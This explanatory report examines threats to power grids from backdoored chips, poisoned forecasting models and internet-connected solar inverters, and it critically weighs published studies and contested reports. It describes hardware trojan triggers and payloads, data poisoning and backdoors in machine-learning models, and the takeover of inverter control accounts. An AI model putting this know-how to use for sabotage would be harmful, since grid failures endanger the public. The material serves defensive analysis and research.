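# Cyber and supply-chain threats to AI-enabled power grids: backdoored chips, malicious algorithms and cascading failures

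## How a power grid stays in balance, and where AI and imported electronics enter it

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines and control equipment that delivers electricity at the moment people use it. Grids increasingly rely on electronics that utilities and households buy through global supply chains, and on AI models that forecast demand, look for faults and advise control-room operators. Both give outsiders a way in, because someone who alters a chip, program, measurement or model can change what the physical grid does, possibly from another continent. The harm depends largely on physics and on defences that engineers built against storms and equipment failures, long before software was a concern.

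### From the power station to the socket

Large power stations use steam, gas or falling water to spin generators. Transformers then raise the voltage of the electricity, because sending the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and so loses less energy as heat in the wires. These high-voltage lines form the transmission network. Near towns, substations lower the voltage again, and distribution lines carry the power to customers. Like water pressure, voltage differs from place to place, and it drops toward the far end of a heavily loaded line. Operators keep it within a set range everywhere on the grid, because equipment malfunctions or disconnects when the voltage is outside that range.

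Customers now also feed electricity into the grid. The small generators, batteries and controllable loads spread across a grid are called distributed energy resources. Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which flows one way, but the grid runs on alternating current, which keeps reversing direction. An inverter converts direct current to alternating current using fast electronic switches controlled by a small computer. Its software sets how much power the inverter delivers and when it disconnects.

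### Frequency and inertia

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and much of the world, and 60 in North America. This rate is the grid's frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). Conventional generators across a connected grid spin in step with it, so frequency, unlike voltage, is nearly the same everywhere on the grid. If a power station fails, customers keep drawing as much power as before. The remaining generators make up the difference with energy from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

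Inertia is the energy in spinning generators that slows this change. A simple formula gives the rate at which frequency starts to fall:

initial rate of change = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

The 2 in the denominator is there because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of its energy. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 2 GW of generation when its generators store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to supply 200 GW for one second. The frequency starts to fall at 2 × 50 ÷ (2 × 200) = 0.25 Hz per second. In a grid with half the stored energy, the same loss gives 0.5 Hz per second. If both grids start cutting off customers at 49 Hz and nothing else intervenes, the first reaches that point in four seconds and the second in two.

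Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a primer from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, model a simplified grid of thirty identical 1,000-megawatt (MW) generators running at 60 Hz. When one fails, the other 29 have about 115 GW-seconds of stored kinetic energy, and the frequency drops by 0.26 Hz per second, which agrees with the formula. The frequency reaches 59.5 Hz, where most US grids begin to disconnect customers, in about 1.8 seconds. Some motors draw less power as they slow, and others add a little inertia. Including both effects extends the time to 2.2 seconds.

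A larger loss leaves disproportionately less time to respond. In the same toy grid, a 2,000 MW failure leaves about one second, and a 500 MW failure leaves more than six. This is because demand falls along with frequency. At 59.6 Hz it has dropped by about 300 MW, which offsets most of the smaller loss but little of the larger one. An attacker who can remove a few hundred megawatts is therefore at a more than proportional disadvantage to one who can remove a few thousand.

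Inertia only slows the fall in frequency. Within seconds, controllers on the remaining generators open valves to admit more steam or water, if those machines were running below full output. Over the following minutes, operators use other reserves to return the frequency to normal. *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, also describes how automatic reserves and the fall in demand affect the dip in frequency. If the frequency still falls too far, circuit breakers disconnect blocks of customers in stages to save the rest of the grid.

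Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters and do not inherently add inertia, but they can respond to a falling frequency many times faster than a steam valve can. Denholm and colleagues conclude that declining inertia poses no significant barrier to wind and solar growth in most of the United States, and point to Texas, where wind supplied 58% of the power at one moment in 2019. That seems right as engineering, but inverters create a security risk because their software determines whether they help, idle or disconnect. Whoever controls that software controls part of the grid's replacement for inertia, whereas a spinning rotor releases its energy regardless of any programming.

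### Relays, control rooms and the N-1 rule

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency and automatically opens a circuit breaker to disconnect equipment when a reading goes outside set limits, often within a tenth of a second. This keeps transformers from burning and people from being electrocuted. But when a relay disconnects a power line, the power that line was carrying shifts immediately to other lines. If one of those overloads, its relay disconnects it too. A cascading failure is a sequence like this, in which each outage helps cause the next.

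Control rooms work more slowly. They depend on operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Measurements arrive every few seconds from across the grid, some of them late, noisy or missing. Software uses them to calculate the grid's voltages and power flows, a process called state estimation. Other programs use the result for dispatch, which means deciding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at low cost without overloading any line. Operators monitor this process, approve or override decisions, and coordinate by phone.

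Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical lines feed a town and each can carry 100 MW. A demand of 120 MW puts only 60 MW on each line, but it breaks the rule because losing one line would put all 120 MW on the other. The operator must hold the total flow to 100 MW or have another remedy ready. Control-room software checks compliance throughout the day by removing each component in turn from a computer model of the grid.

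The rule suits accidents, which mostly affect one component at a time, but it works less well for identical electronics because many can fail together. Planners don't count a 5-kilowatt household inverter as a major component, but 400,000 of them at full output supply 2 GW. If a shared flaw or command stopped them all in the same second, the frequency of the 50 Hz grid above would start to fall at the same 0.25 Hz per second. A grid that holds reserves for a 2 GW loss should ride through this. The grid is at risk when the common failure is larger than the biggest single loss that planners allowed for.

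### Where grids use AI in 2025 and 2026

Most fast-acting grid automation contains no AI. Relays follow fixed limits, generator controllers follow fixed curves, and dispatch programs solve an optimisation problem defined by engineers. AI, in practice mostly machine learning, has been added alongside these systems, largely to give advice.

The clearest inventory of AI tools from a grid operator is ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electric load. In August 2025 it described two deployed forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, both in total and for each battery. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are large customers that can change their demand. Both tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every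 hour. They average the output of seven machine-learning models and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff read the results on an internal web page, so the tools have an advisory role.

A third ERCOT tool, which was still in development, would search for abnormal market prices and the bad data behind them. ERCOT was building it because it had found that most pricing anomalies came from erroneous inputs to its real-time dispatch program, and that some problems could go undetected for over six months. These errors were accidental, and nothing suggests that they endangered supply. Still, they are evidence from a working grid that bad data can remain in a dispatch system for a long time even when no attacker is trying to hide it.

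The other uses of AI in ERCOT's paper are possibilities. Machine learning could speed up the calculation of secure power flows, schedule batteries, predict equipment failures and correct the existing forecast of inertia. Language models could read the state of the grid and recommend emergency steps, such as disconnecting customers, but ERCOT warned that they lacked safety guardrails and brought cybersecurity risks. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern US states, was also cautious. It wrote in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

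Fault detection is at a similar stage. A broken line lying on dry ground may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, but neural networks might recognise the pattern. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from PSRC, a committee of the engineering society IEEE, lists that use under "Emerging Applications", along with early detection of voltage instability.

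Individual utilities have gone further than ERCOT's list suggests. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade outlet's reporting, they already use deep learning for load and weather forecasts, managing trees near lines, demand response (paying customers to shift their use) and aggregating distributed energy resources. The last two come closest to controlling equipment. An aggregator's software typically sends charge and discharge instructions to thousands of batteries without a person approving each one.

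The line between advising and acting is also blurry. A forecast shown on a screen is advice, but once it flows automatically into the program that schedules tomorrow's power stations, it helps to decide which generators will run. If the forecast is too low, fewer generators start. The grid then has less spare capacity and less stored energy, since a generator contributes inertia only while it is running. Operators have hours to notice and correct this, compared with seconds when an inverter disconnects.

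### The New York inquiry

Regulators still lack basic information about these uses. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every AI system in their operations within 60 days, by mid-November, and to disclose their policies for those systems. The order opens an inquiry, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Coverage of the order reports concerns and questions, but no findings yet about any utility's systems.

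Utility Dive reports that the concerns include invented answers, misconfiguration, cyberattack and what the commission calls "functional brittleness". The order also cites current uses of AI. Utilities use it to model outages and electricity use, the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for vegetation management, and National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) similarly describes inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and none of these examples involves AI opening a breaker.

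The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. Judging the damage a compromised model could do first requires knowing what its output connects to, which may be more useful than knowing the type of model. The commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the reports could list a weather model that only displays its results on a screen alongside a program that commands batteries.

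### One inverter and one forecast, from supplier to operation

Many parties handle a household solar inverter before it produces any power, and several still have access to it afterwards. The table follows the controller in a generic inverter and lists opportunities to tamper with it. The list is not evidence that anyone has done so.

| Step | Who could alter the controller | What they could change |
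| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | The chip designer; suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software | The logic of the circuit |
| Chip manufacture | Staff at the factory and at its mask supplier | The physical circuit |
| Packaging and distribution | Packaging firms, brokers, distributors | Which chip goes into the box |
| Board assembly | The contract manufacturer | Added or substituted parts, including radios |
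| Firmware (the built-in software) | The inverter maker's programmers; authors of code they reuse | How the inverter responds to voltage and frequency |
| Installation | The installer | Settings and passwords |
| Operation | The manufacturer, an aggregator, the owner, or anyone who takes over their accounts | Output, settings and, through updates, the firmware |
| Repair | The service contractor | Replacement boards and software |

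The top and bottom of the table pose different problems. Someone at a chip factory could tamper with a great many devices, and their owners would have trouble finding the change. But that person may not know which products the chips will enter, and needs a way to trigger the hidden function at the right time. The operator of a manufacturer's update service can already see which inverters are online and change their behaviour through a legitimate channel. A stolen administrator's password may therefore be worth more to an attacker than a doctored chip, and it surely costs less. An installer's mistake or malice usually affects only the houses on that installer's list.

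A forecasting model has no factory, but its supply chain is no shorter. Suppose that a utility buys a model that predicts tomorrow's demand.

| Step | Who could alter the model | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical data | Meter operators, weather-data vendors, the utility's database staff | The records that the model learns from |
| Borrowed software | Maintainers of open-source code; publishers of pre-trained models | The code, or the model's starting point |
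| Training | The vendor's developers; the company that hosts their computers | The finished model |
| Delivery | The vendor, or anyone who controls its update channel | The file that the utility installs |
| Computing hardware | Chip makers and server assemblers | The calculations themselves |
| Daily operation | Anyone who can alter incoming weather or grid data | The inputs for a particular day |
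| Use of the forecast | Operators and administrators of the scheduling software | Whether anyone checks, adjusts or overrides it |
| Retraining | Everyone in the first three rows, again | The next version |

Retraining is the one stage of a forecasting model's life that has no counterpart in an inverter's. The inverter's chip stays as the factory made it, but the model needs continual tuning because the grid around it changes, and each round is another opportunity to corrupt it. ERCOT says that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent and scattered, and that few of its staff have a background in machine learning. Both conditions would make corruption harder to spot. ERCOT also says that data not previously considered sensitive may need protection once a model relies on it for critical decisions. An old archive of meter readings is one example.

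Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, reduces the error from an alteration that affects only some of them. If one of seven models is off by 700 MW and the rest are right, the average is off by 100 MW. But if all seven learned from the same corrupted records and are each off by 700 MW in the same direction, the average is also off by 700 MW.

### The routes of attack

The two tables contain most of the routes that researchers study. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture. It is one form of backdoor, a hidden function in a device or model that someone other than its owner can activate. Researchers describe a backdoor by its trigger (the condition that activates it) and its payload (the harmful action that follows). An attacker who gains control of an inverter's remote connection can do similar harm without a hidden circuit.

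Attacks on AI models differ in when the attacker makes the change. Data poisoning alters the training data so that the resulting model makes errors, and it can also plant a backdoor in the model. An adversarial attack slightly alters the model's input during use to cause an error, without changing the model itself. False data injection is older and does not require AI. The attacker alters measurements so that grid software, especially state estimation, miscalculates the condition of the grid.

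Neither table includes attacks made through the grid's customers. A load-altering attack disturbs a grid by switching or modulating electricity demand, and AI data centres are now large enough customers for this to matter. The frequency formula also applies to a loss of demand, with the sign reversed. If 2 GW of demand vanishes from the 50 Hz grid with 200 GW-seconds of stored energy, the generators speed up and the frequency starts to rise by 0.25 Hz per second.

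## How a malicious circuit is hidden in a chip, and how it is looked for

The hardware trojan takes the most preparation of these routes. Someone must alter a circuit long before the device reaches a grid, and the change must go undetected in every check along the way. Researchers have built working trojans in laboratories, but nobody has publicly shown that one has disturbed a power grid.

### From design file to finished chip

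Most companies that design chips don't make them. Their engineers describe a circuit in code, usually combining their own work with ready-made blocks from other firms. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which is a drawing of the transistors and wires. The designers send the layout file to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip.

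*Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (Sillman and Suresh, 2023) names sellers of design blocks, design insiders and the foundry as possible attackers, all of which are already listed in the inverter table. An outsider could also intercept the layout file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's storage, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). A foundry employee with access to the files could change them alone.

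Which checks can find a trojan depends on when it was inserted. Reviewers who examine the netlist can't find a trojan that the foundry adds later. Inspectors with a microscope compare the finished chip with the layout file, so a trojan that was already in the file won't show up as a difference.

### Triggers and payloads

A trojan that misbehaved all the time would fail its first test, so a typical one stays dormant until its trigger activates it. A digital trigger waits for a pattern of ones and zeros, a sequence of events or a count of clock ticks. If it waits for one specific 64-bit pattern, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a tester trying a billion every second would need 585 years to try them all. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, write that triggers are often this rare.

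An analogue trigger responds to a physical quantity such as voltage, current or temperature. The best-known example is A2, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2016. It collects a little electric charge each time a certain wire switches, and activates once the charge passes a threshold. The researchers manufactured a processor containing A2 and showed that A2 worked. Many analogue triggers depend on a fixed threshold, so testers have some chance of setting one off by running the chip across its full range of operating conditions.

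In *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025), Achamyeleh, Xiang and colleagues designed a trigger that responds to how fast a sensor reading changes. A temperature reading can climb unusually quickly and still stay within its normal range. Testers usually check a chip at several temperatures but not at different rates of change. They could add rapid changes, but they would have to guess which sensor the trigger uses and how fast its reading must change.

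The payload can leak data, corrupt a calculation or stop the chip. In a chip that runs an AI model, it could change the model's output. A payload can also disrupt power electronics. The controller in a power converter switches transistors on and off thousands of times a second, and the timing of the switching sets the output voltage. If a payload holds one of those transistors permanently on or off, the converter produces the wrong voltage. In a simulation by Sillman and Suresh, a very small trojan of this kind raised a converter's output from 1 volt to 1.2 volts, which might be enough to make a processor fail.

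### The Irvine inverter study

Achamyeleh and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried to trace the effects of one trojan from a circuit to a blackout, though their evidence gets weaker as the scale increases. The trojan would occupy less than 14 square micrometres of an inverter's control chip, so several hundred copies would fit on the cut end of a human hair.

| Part of the attack | What the team did |
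| --- | --- |
| The 14-square-micrometre circuit | Drew the layout, but reported no manufactured chip |
| The trojan's behaviour | Imitated it with a programmable chip and separate components on a breadboard |
| Damage to an inverter | Laboratory test on one Texas Instruments solar inverter kit, in a 140-watt set-up |
| Other ways to disrupt the inverter | Circuit simulations only |
| Effect on a grid | Simulation of a 13-bus test system |

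In the laboratory test, the imitation trojan disabled a part of the inverter that absorbs voltage spikes, and the spikes quickly destroyed a driver chip, which operates the power transistors. Short circuits then damaged other parts. Replacing the driver chip didn't fix the inverter, so the team had to abandon the remaining hardware tests. The damage was worse than their simulations had predicted. The test is good evidence that a trojan in the right place could destroy this inverter, although a finished product might have better protection.

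The team also claims that a single compromised 100-kilowatt (kW) inverter could start a cascading failure and black out a grid. In the 13-bus test system, which represents the local network of a small town (a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect), the inverter supplies nearly 4% of the total demand of about 2.6 MW. In a national grid with 50 GW of demand, the same share would be 1.9 GW, or about 19,000 such inverters. If the 50 Hz grid in the earlier example lost one of them, its frequency would start to fall at about 0.00001 Hz per second, which operators wouldn't notice.

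The result is doubtful even for the small town. The model includes a 1,000 MW main generator, nearly 400 times the town's demand and 10,000 times the size of the lost inverter. That generator should easily cover the loss, but the simulated frequency falls because the team assumed that the other generators had no spare capacity at peak demand. On that assumption, an ordinary breakdown of the same inverter would also bring down the grid, and the N-1 rule exists to stop operators from running a system that way.

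Achamyeleh and colleagues also wrongly state that under the standard IEEE 1547 the grid shuts down below 59.3 Hz. That standard covers how distributed energy resources connect and disconnect, and it doesn't set a point at which a whole grid must shut down. In two further simulations, the inverter stayed connected but delivered a low or lopsided voltage. Both ended in voltage collapse, which the team again attributed to a lack of spare power elsewhere in the system.

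A trojan in thousands of inverters would be more serious, but this trigger is poorly suited to an attack on that scale because someone near each inverter has to cause the change in its sensor reading. The team cited earlier research to argue that this is possible without touching the device. Doing it at 19,000 sites at once would be a huge operation.

### Reviewing the design

A trojan is cheapest to fix if it is found during design review, because the chip can be redesigned instead of recalled. The review requires the netlist, which a chip designer has but a utility buying inverters normally doesn't. The utility therefore depends on a review by someone several steps up the supply chain.

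Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a circuit obeys certain rules, for example that a secret key never reaches an output. According to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025), such proofs offer strong guarantees but take a lot of computation on large circuits. They also cover only the rules that someone thought to write down. Language models can help write rules and tests, but Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, insist that engineers still check the results by simulation and formal proof.

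Most recent research instead trains machine-learning models to spot suspicious gates. Nearly all of it uses Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits in which researchers have planted trojans. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, 2026) reports finding 99.59% of trojan gates in Trust-Hub circuits, but its table contains errors. For one circuit, it lists a detection rate of 78% but no missed gates.

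Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same host circuits, each with a different trojan, so a model may be tested on nearly the same circuit it was trained on. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this overlap raises detection scores. They took 16 circuits from five families and compared ordinary random testing with a stricter test, in which the model had not been trained on any version of the test circuit. Under the stricter test, the share of trojan gates found fell from 85% to 39% for one common type of model, a random forest, and from 94% to 55% for a second type, XGBoost. In the four families with more than one version, all but two of 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version of the same circuit.

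Five families are too few to predict the drop on other chips, and results varied widely between them. The models found at least 92% of the trojan gates in one family and no more than 20% in another. But both of these models showed a drop on every family, and changing the random seeds or the choice of circuits didn't remove it.

*SALTY* (2025) is a counterexample. It describes a detector built for unfamiliar circuits, and Whitten and colleagues quote its detection rate as 98.47% on families absent from its training data. Their own best model had a lower rate on an easier, random split of the gates, finding 50 of 72 trojan gates (69%) and flagging 54 harmless ones. It used only five simple measurements per gate, compared with SALTY's 125.

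| Study | Relation between training and test circuits | Trojan gates found | Harmless gates flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhunia and colleagues | Both from Trust-Hub | 99.59% | 0.02% |
| Whitten and colleagues | Random split of the same gates | 69% | 0.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, XGBoost | Random split of the same gates | 94% | 0.11% |
| Xiao and colleagues, XGBoost | Unfamiliar family | 55% | 0.74% |
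| *SALTY* | Unfamiliar family | 98.47% | 1.86% |

Trojan gates are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate (last column) produces far more false alarms than real detections. In a chip with a million gates, a rate of 1.86% would give about 18,600 false alarms. An engineer would have to examine each of them to find a trojan that might consist of a few dozen gates.

In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) avoid using labelled training examples. Their software learns the regular patterns within a chip and ranks its gates by how unusual they look. The top 10% of the list contains 60% of trojan gates on average, but this ranges from 10% to 100% across circuits. On their largest design, with 9.87 million nodes, the top 10% included 154 of the 171 trojan gates, along with more than 980,000 others. The software can therefore narrow a search, but someone still has to inspect the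 highest-ranked gates. The method does not cover analogue trojans.

Another reason to distrust benchmark scores is that the benchmark circuits are small. Those in Trust-Hub have at most tens of thousands of gates, while a modern chip can have many millions. In a 2025 study, Popryho and colleagues trained three detectors on Trust-Hub and tested them on designs with up to 1.8 million nodes, into which they had inserted harmless imitations of trojans. One detector couldn't process the larger designs. The best had an accuracy of 49% to 70% and never located the exact trigger.

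The trojans are also unrepresentative. Researchers made the Trust-Hub examples by hand, and a detector may simply learn patterns in how they were designed. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated new trojans in *TrojanGYM*, and modern detectors missed up to 68.75% of them. An attacker's trojan might be easier or harder to find than these, and nobody has a collection of real ones to test against.

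### Testing and measuring the finished chip

Manufacturers already run functional tests on finished chips to catch faults, feeding in signals and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This is cheap, does no damage and can catch a crude trojan. But an infected chip gives the right answers unless the test happens to meet the trigger's condition, and the 64-bit example shows how unlikely that can be. Designers can build an extra detection circuit into the chip, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that the foundry could tamper with that too.

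A dormant trojan still draws a little power and may slow a signal slightly. Engineers can look for these effects by comparing a chip's power use or timing with that of a chip they trust. The equipment costs less than a microscope laboratory, but a trusted chip may not exist. Ordinary variation between chips, temperature changes and electrical noise can also hide a small difference. Even when the difference is clear, engineers learn little about where on the chip the trojan is.

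*Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) tested how much a dormant trojan must disturb a chip's power use to be detected. The model detected simulated dormant trojans with 92% accuracy when the disturbance was 5% of peak power. Accuracy fell to 80% at 3% and to 56%, little better than chance, at 1%. The power measurements came from real hardware, but the researchers imitated dormant trojans by adding random noise. A real trojan would probably leave a more regular pattern, which might be easier or harder to recognise.

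Such measurements would probably not find the Irvine trojan. Its designers estimate that it would use less than a billionth of a watt and take up less than one two-millionth of the chip. The 2015 paper on countermeasures gives a rule of thumb that power and timing measurements can find a trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. The Irvine circuit is at least 200 times smaller than the smaller of those limits. These figures are calculations, and Achamyeleh and colleagues didn't run any detection method on a manufactured copy.

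### Inspecting the chip under a microscope

Imaging can reveal a trojan without activating it. An inspector grinds or etches away part of the chip and photographs what remains with an electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the layout file. This destroys the chip, so an inspector can check only a sample and must assume the rest of the batch is the same. The work also takes expensive equipment and many hours. Costs rise with the detail required. The 2015 paper cites an estimate that a good image of the contact layer, where the transistors meet the wiring, costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but currently needs a particle accelerator to reach similar detail.

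Chip designers assemble most circuits from a library of standard cells, each containing a few transistors that perform a simple function. Dorschel and colleagues studied microscope images of four real chips, made with 90- to 28-nanometre technology. Other researchers had substituted some cells in the chips as a test, and the team's software found every substitution. But it couldn't detect every possible substitution, because in three of the four libraries, at least one pair of cells had different functions and the same visible pattern. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs. In most lookalike pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other, so a swap could reverse a decision inside the chip.

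The team designed two processors in which swapping a few cells disabled a security check, but didn't manufacture them. Designers can make such swaps easier to detect by avoiding cells that look alike. This is a better solution than sharper images, which won't help if the cells look the same. For the 28-nanometre design, it meant giving up nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert a forbidden cell, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged there. These increases are small, but the defence works only against swapped cells and requires a trustworthy layout file.

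Imaging might also detect the Irvine trojan more reliably than its designers suggest. They argue that inspectors would overlook such a small circuit among the filler cells that occupy unused parts of a chip. Software that compares every cell with the layout should be less likely to miss it, provided that someone pays for the inspection and the sample includes the infected chip.

### Documented and disputed cases

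The well-documented cases of hardware tampering involve finished equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance implants and sent the packages on. In September 2024, explosives hidden in pagers and walkie-talkies before delivery killed dozens of people across Lebanon. Achamyeleh and colleagues cite that attack as a reason to worry about malicious circuits. It shows that an attacker can corrupt a supply chain, but it did not require anyone to alter a chip at a foundry.

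The most famous claim about a chip itself dates from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of chip whose logic the customer can configure. Its American maker, Actel, by then part of Microsemi, sold it for military and industrial use. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, they reported undocumented functions in the silicon and a key that unlocked them. With that key, someone with physical access to the chip could read or change its supposedly protected configuration.

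The finding is strong evidence that the chip allowed undocumented access, though it is only weak evidence of sabotage. Some news reports blamed China, but the researchers had offered no evidence of that. Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the chip had an internal facility for factory tests, which was disabled in shipped devices and required the customer's own passcode. Other security specialists thought the most likely explanation was a leftover debugging function.

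The 2018 allegation against Supermicro, an American server maker, is less well supported. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro circuit boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied on anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021. Such an attack is technically possible, but nobody has publicly produced a tampered board, and the allegation remains unproven.

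Much of the confusion about what counts as a backdoor comes from debugging functions. Engineers need a way into a chip to test it and diagnose faults, and they sometimes leave it in the finished product. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" consisting of 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip found in a vast number of connected devices. The manufacturer, Espressif, replied that the commands were for debugging and that nobody could use them over a radio or internet connection alone. Tarlogic then changed its description to a "hidden feature".

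Intent distinguishes a hardware trojan from a forgotten test function, but any function that an outsider can activate without the owner's knowledge is a backdoor, whatever its designers had in mind. To judge the risk, an investigator would ask whether it works in shipped devices, whether it requires physical access, and whether one key opens every unit. A laboratory can check these things but usually can't establish motive, which is also a difficulty with the undocumented radios that investigators have reportedly found in some solar inverters.

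## Remote access to solar inverters and batteries

Most new inverters already connect openly to the internet, so an outsider who wants to control them from a distance rarely needs a hidden radio. Owners use the connection to check their output on a phone, installers to diagnose faults without a visit, and makers to send new firmware. Some inverters need an extra plug-in device to get online, according to the slides for *SUN:DOWN*, a study by the American security company Forescout. In *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, Abnett, Twidale and Chestney quote the head of a European manufacturers' association as saying that every inverter maker has remote access, including Chinese makers.

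Owners also connect large batteries to the internet to earn money from them. They charge the batteries when power is cheap, sell the power when it is expensive, and get paid for correcting the grid's frequency within a second. Many owners leave the trading to an optimiser, a company whose software sends instructions to batteries at many sites. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* points out that the login used for trading also controls the flow of power.

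### From one login to many devices

A home router normally blocks incoming connections, so the inverter contacts its maker's server and either keeps the connection open or checks in at intervals. The server can then send a new setting, an instruction to stop or a firmware file. The number of devices an intruder can reach depends on whose account they take over. With the 5-kilowatt household inverters from the earlier example, an owner's account controls 5 kW, and the account of an installer with 2,000 customers controls 10 MW. An administrator's account at the maker could control all 400,000 inverters, or 2 GW.

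A firmware update can do more than a command because it can change how an inverter responds to voltage and frequency, and the change remains after an intruder loses access. Many makers therefore sign their updates, which means attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The inverter rejects any file without a valid code. Signing stops an outsider who tampers with a file on its way to the inverter, but it can't stop the maker itself or someone who has stolen the key.

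Criminals or spies could break into a manufacturer's cloud service, wherever the manufacturer is based, or a government could order a manufacturer to misuse its own service. Better software helps protect against break-ins but does little about government orders.

An attacker with cloud access needs no hardware trojan and can reach much more capacity than the Irvine circuit, which needed someone near each inverter. The attacker can also test a command on a few devices first. The owner can end cloud access by unplugging the connection, but a hidden radio could keep the device reachable. Such a radio would therefore matter most at sites that have deliberately blocked cloud access.

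### The Reuters report of hidden radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters that were not listed in the product documents. Over nine months, similar devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers, according to the full text republished by the South African site TechCentral. Utilities typically install firewalls to stop inverters communicating directly with China, but an extra radio could bypass them.

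The account rested on two people who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to talk to the press. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. Reuters could not find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so it is unclear whether the devices were common or rare. One source called them "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid", but the article contains no evidence that anyone had used one, or that the radios could send commands to the inverters' controllers.

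The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". Huawei, the world's largest inverter maker, declined to comment. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finding. It said that manufacturers often fail to document what their products can do, and that buyers need to know about undocumented functions even though they might not be malicious. It also pointed to work on software bills of materials, which list a program's components. These would help only partly, since a radio is hardware and might not be listed.

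A manufacturer might have an innocent reason for including a radio, such as using the same circuit board in several products and offering remote monitoring to customers who pay for it. To rule out this explanation, an investigator would have to publish the model number, show what the radio connects to, and record whether it contacts any outside system.

Later official statements have added little. In September 2025, Reuters reported on a US Federal Highway Administration advisory which said that undocumented cellular radios had been found in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. The advisory is a government document that repeats the claim, not a technical report. A question from a member of the European Parliament, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, cited the press reports as grounds for action but added no new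 evidence. The officials' allegation about the radios remains plausible, but there is no public proof of what the radios were for.

### Flaws in inverter platforms

There is much better evidence of weaknesses in the ordinary connections. Forescout (2025) announced 46 new vulnerabilities in products from Sungrow and Growatt, which are Chinese, and SMA, which is German. All three are among the world's ten leading inverter makers, and some of the vulnerabilities could have let an attacker take control of inverters. Elektor's *Solar Power Inverters* reports that all 46 have since been addressed. Nobody used them to disturb a grid, but they show that buying from a European maker doesn't by itself remove the risk of a break-in.

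The security company Bitdefender titled its research *60 Hurts per Second – How We Got Access to Enough Solar Power to Run the United States*. The solar power in the title is the capacity connected to the platforms it studied, not power that anyone switched off. Besides gaining access, an attacker would have to get a large share of the connected inverters to accept a harmful command at nearly the same moment, while they were generating.

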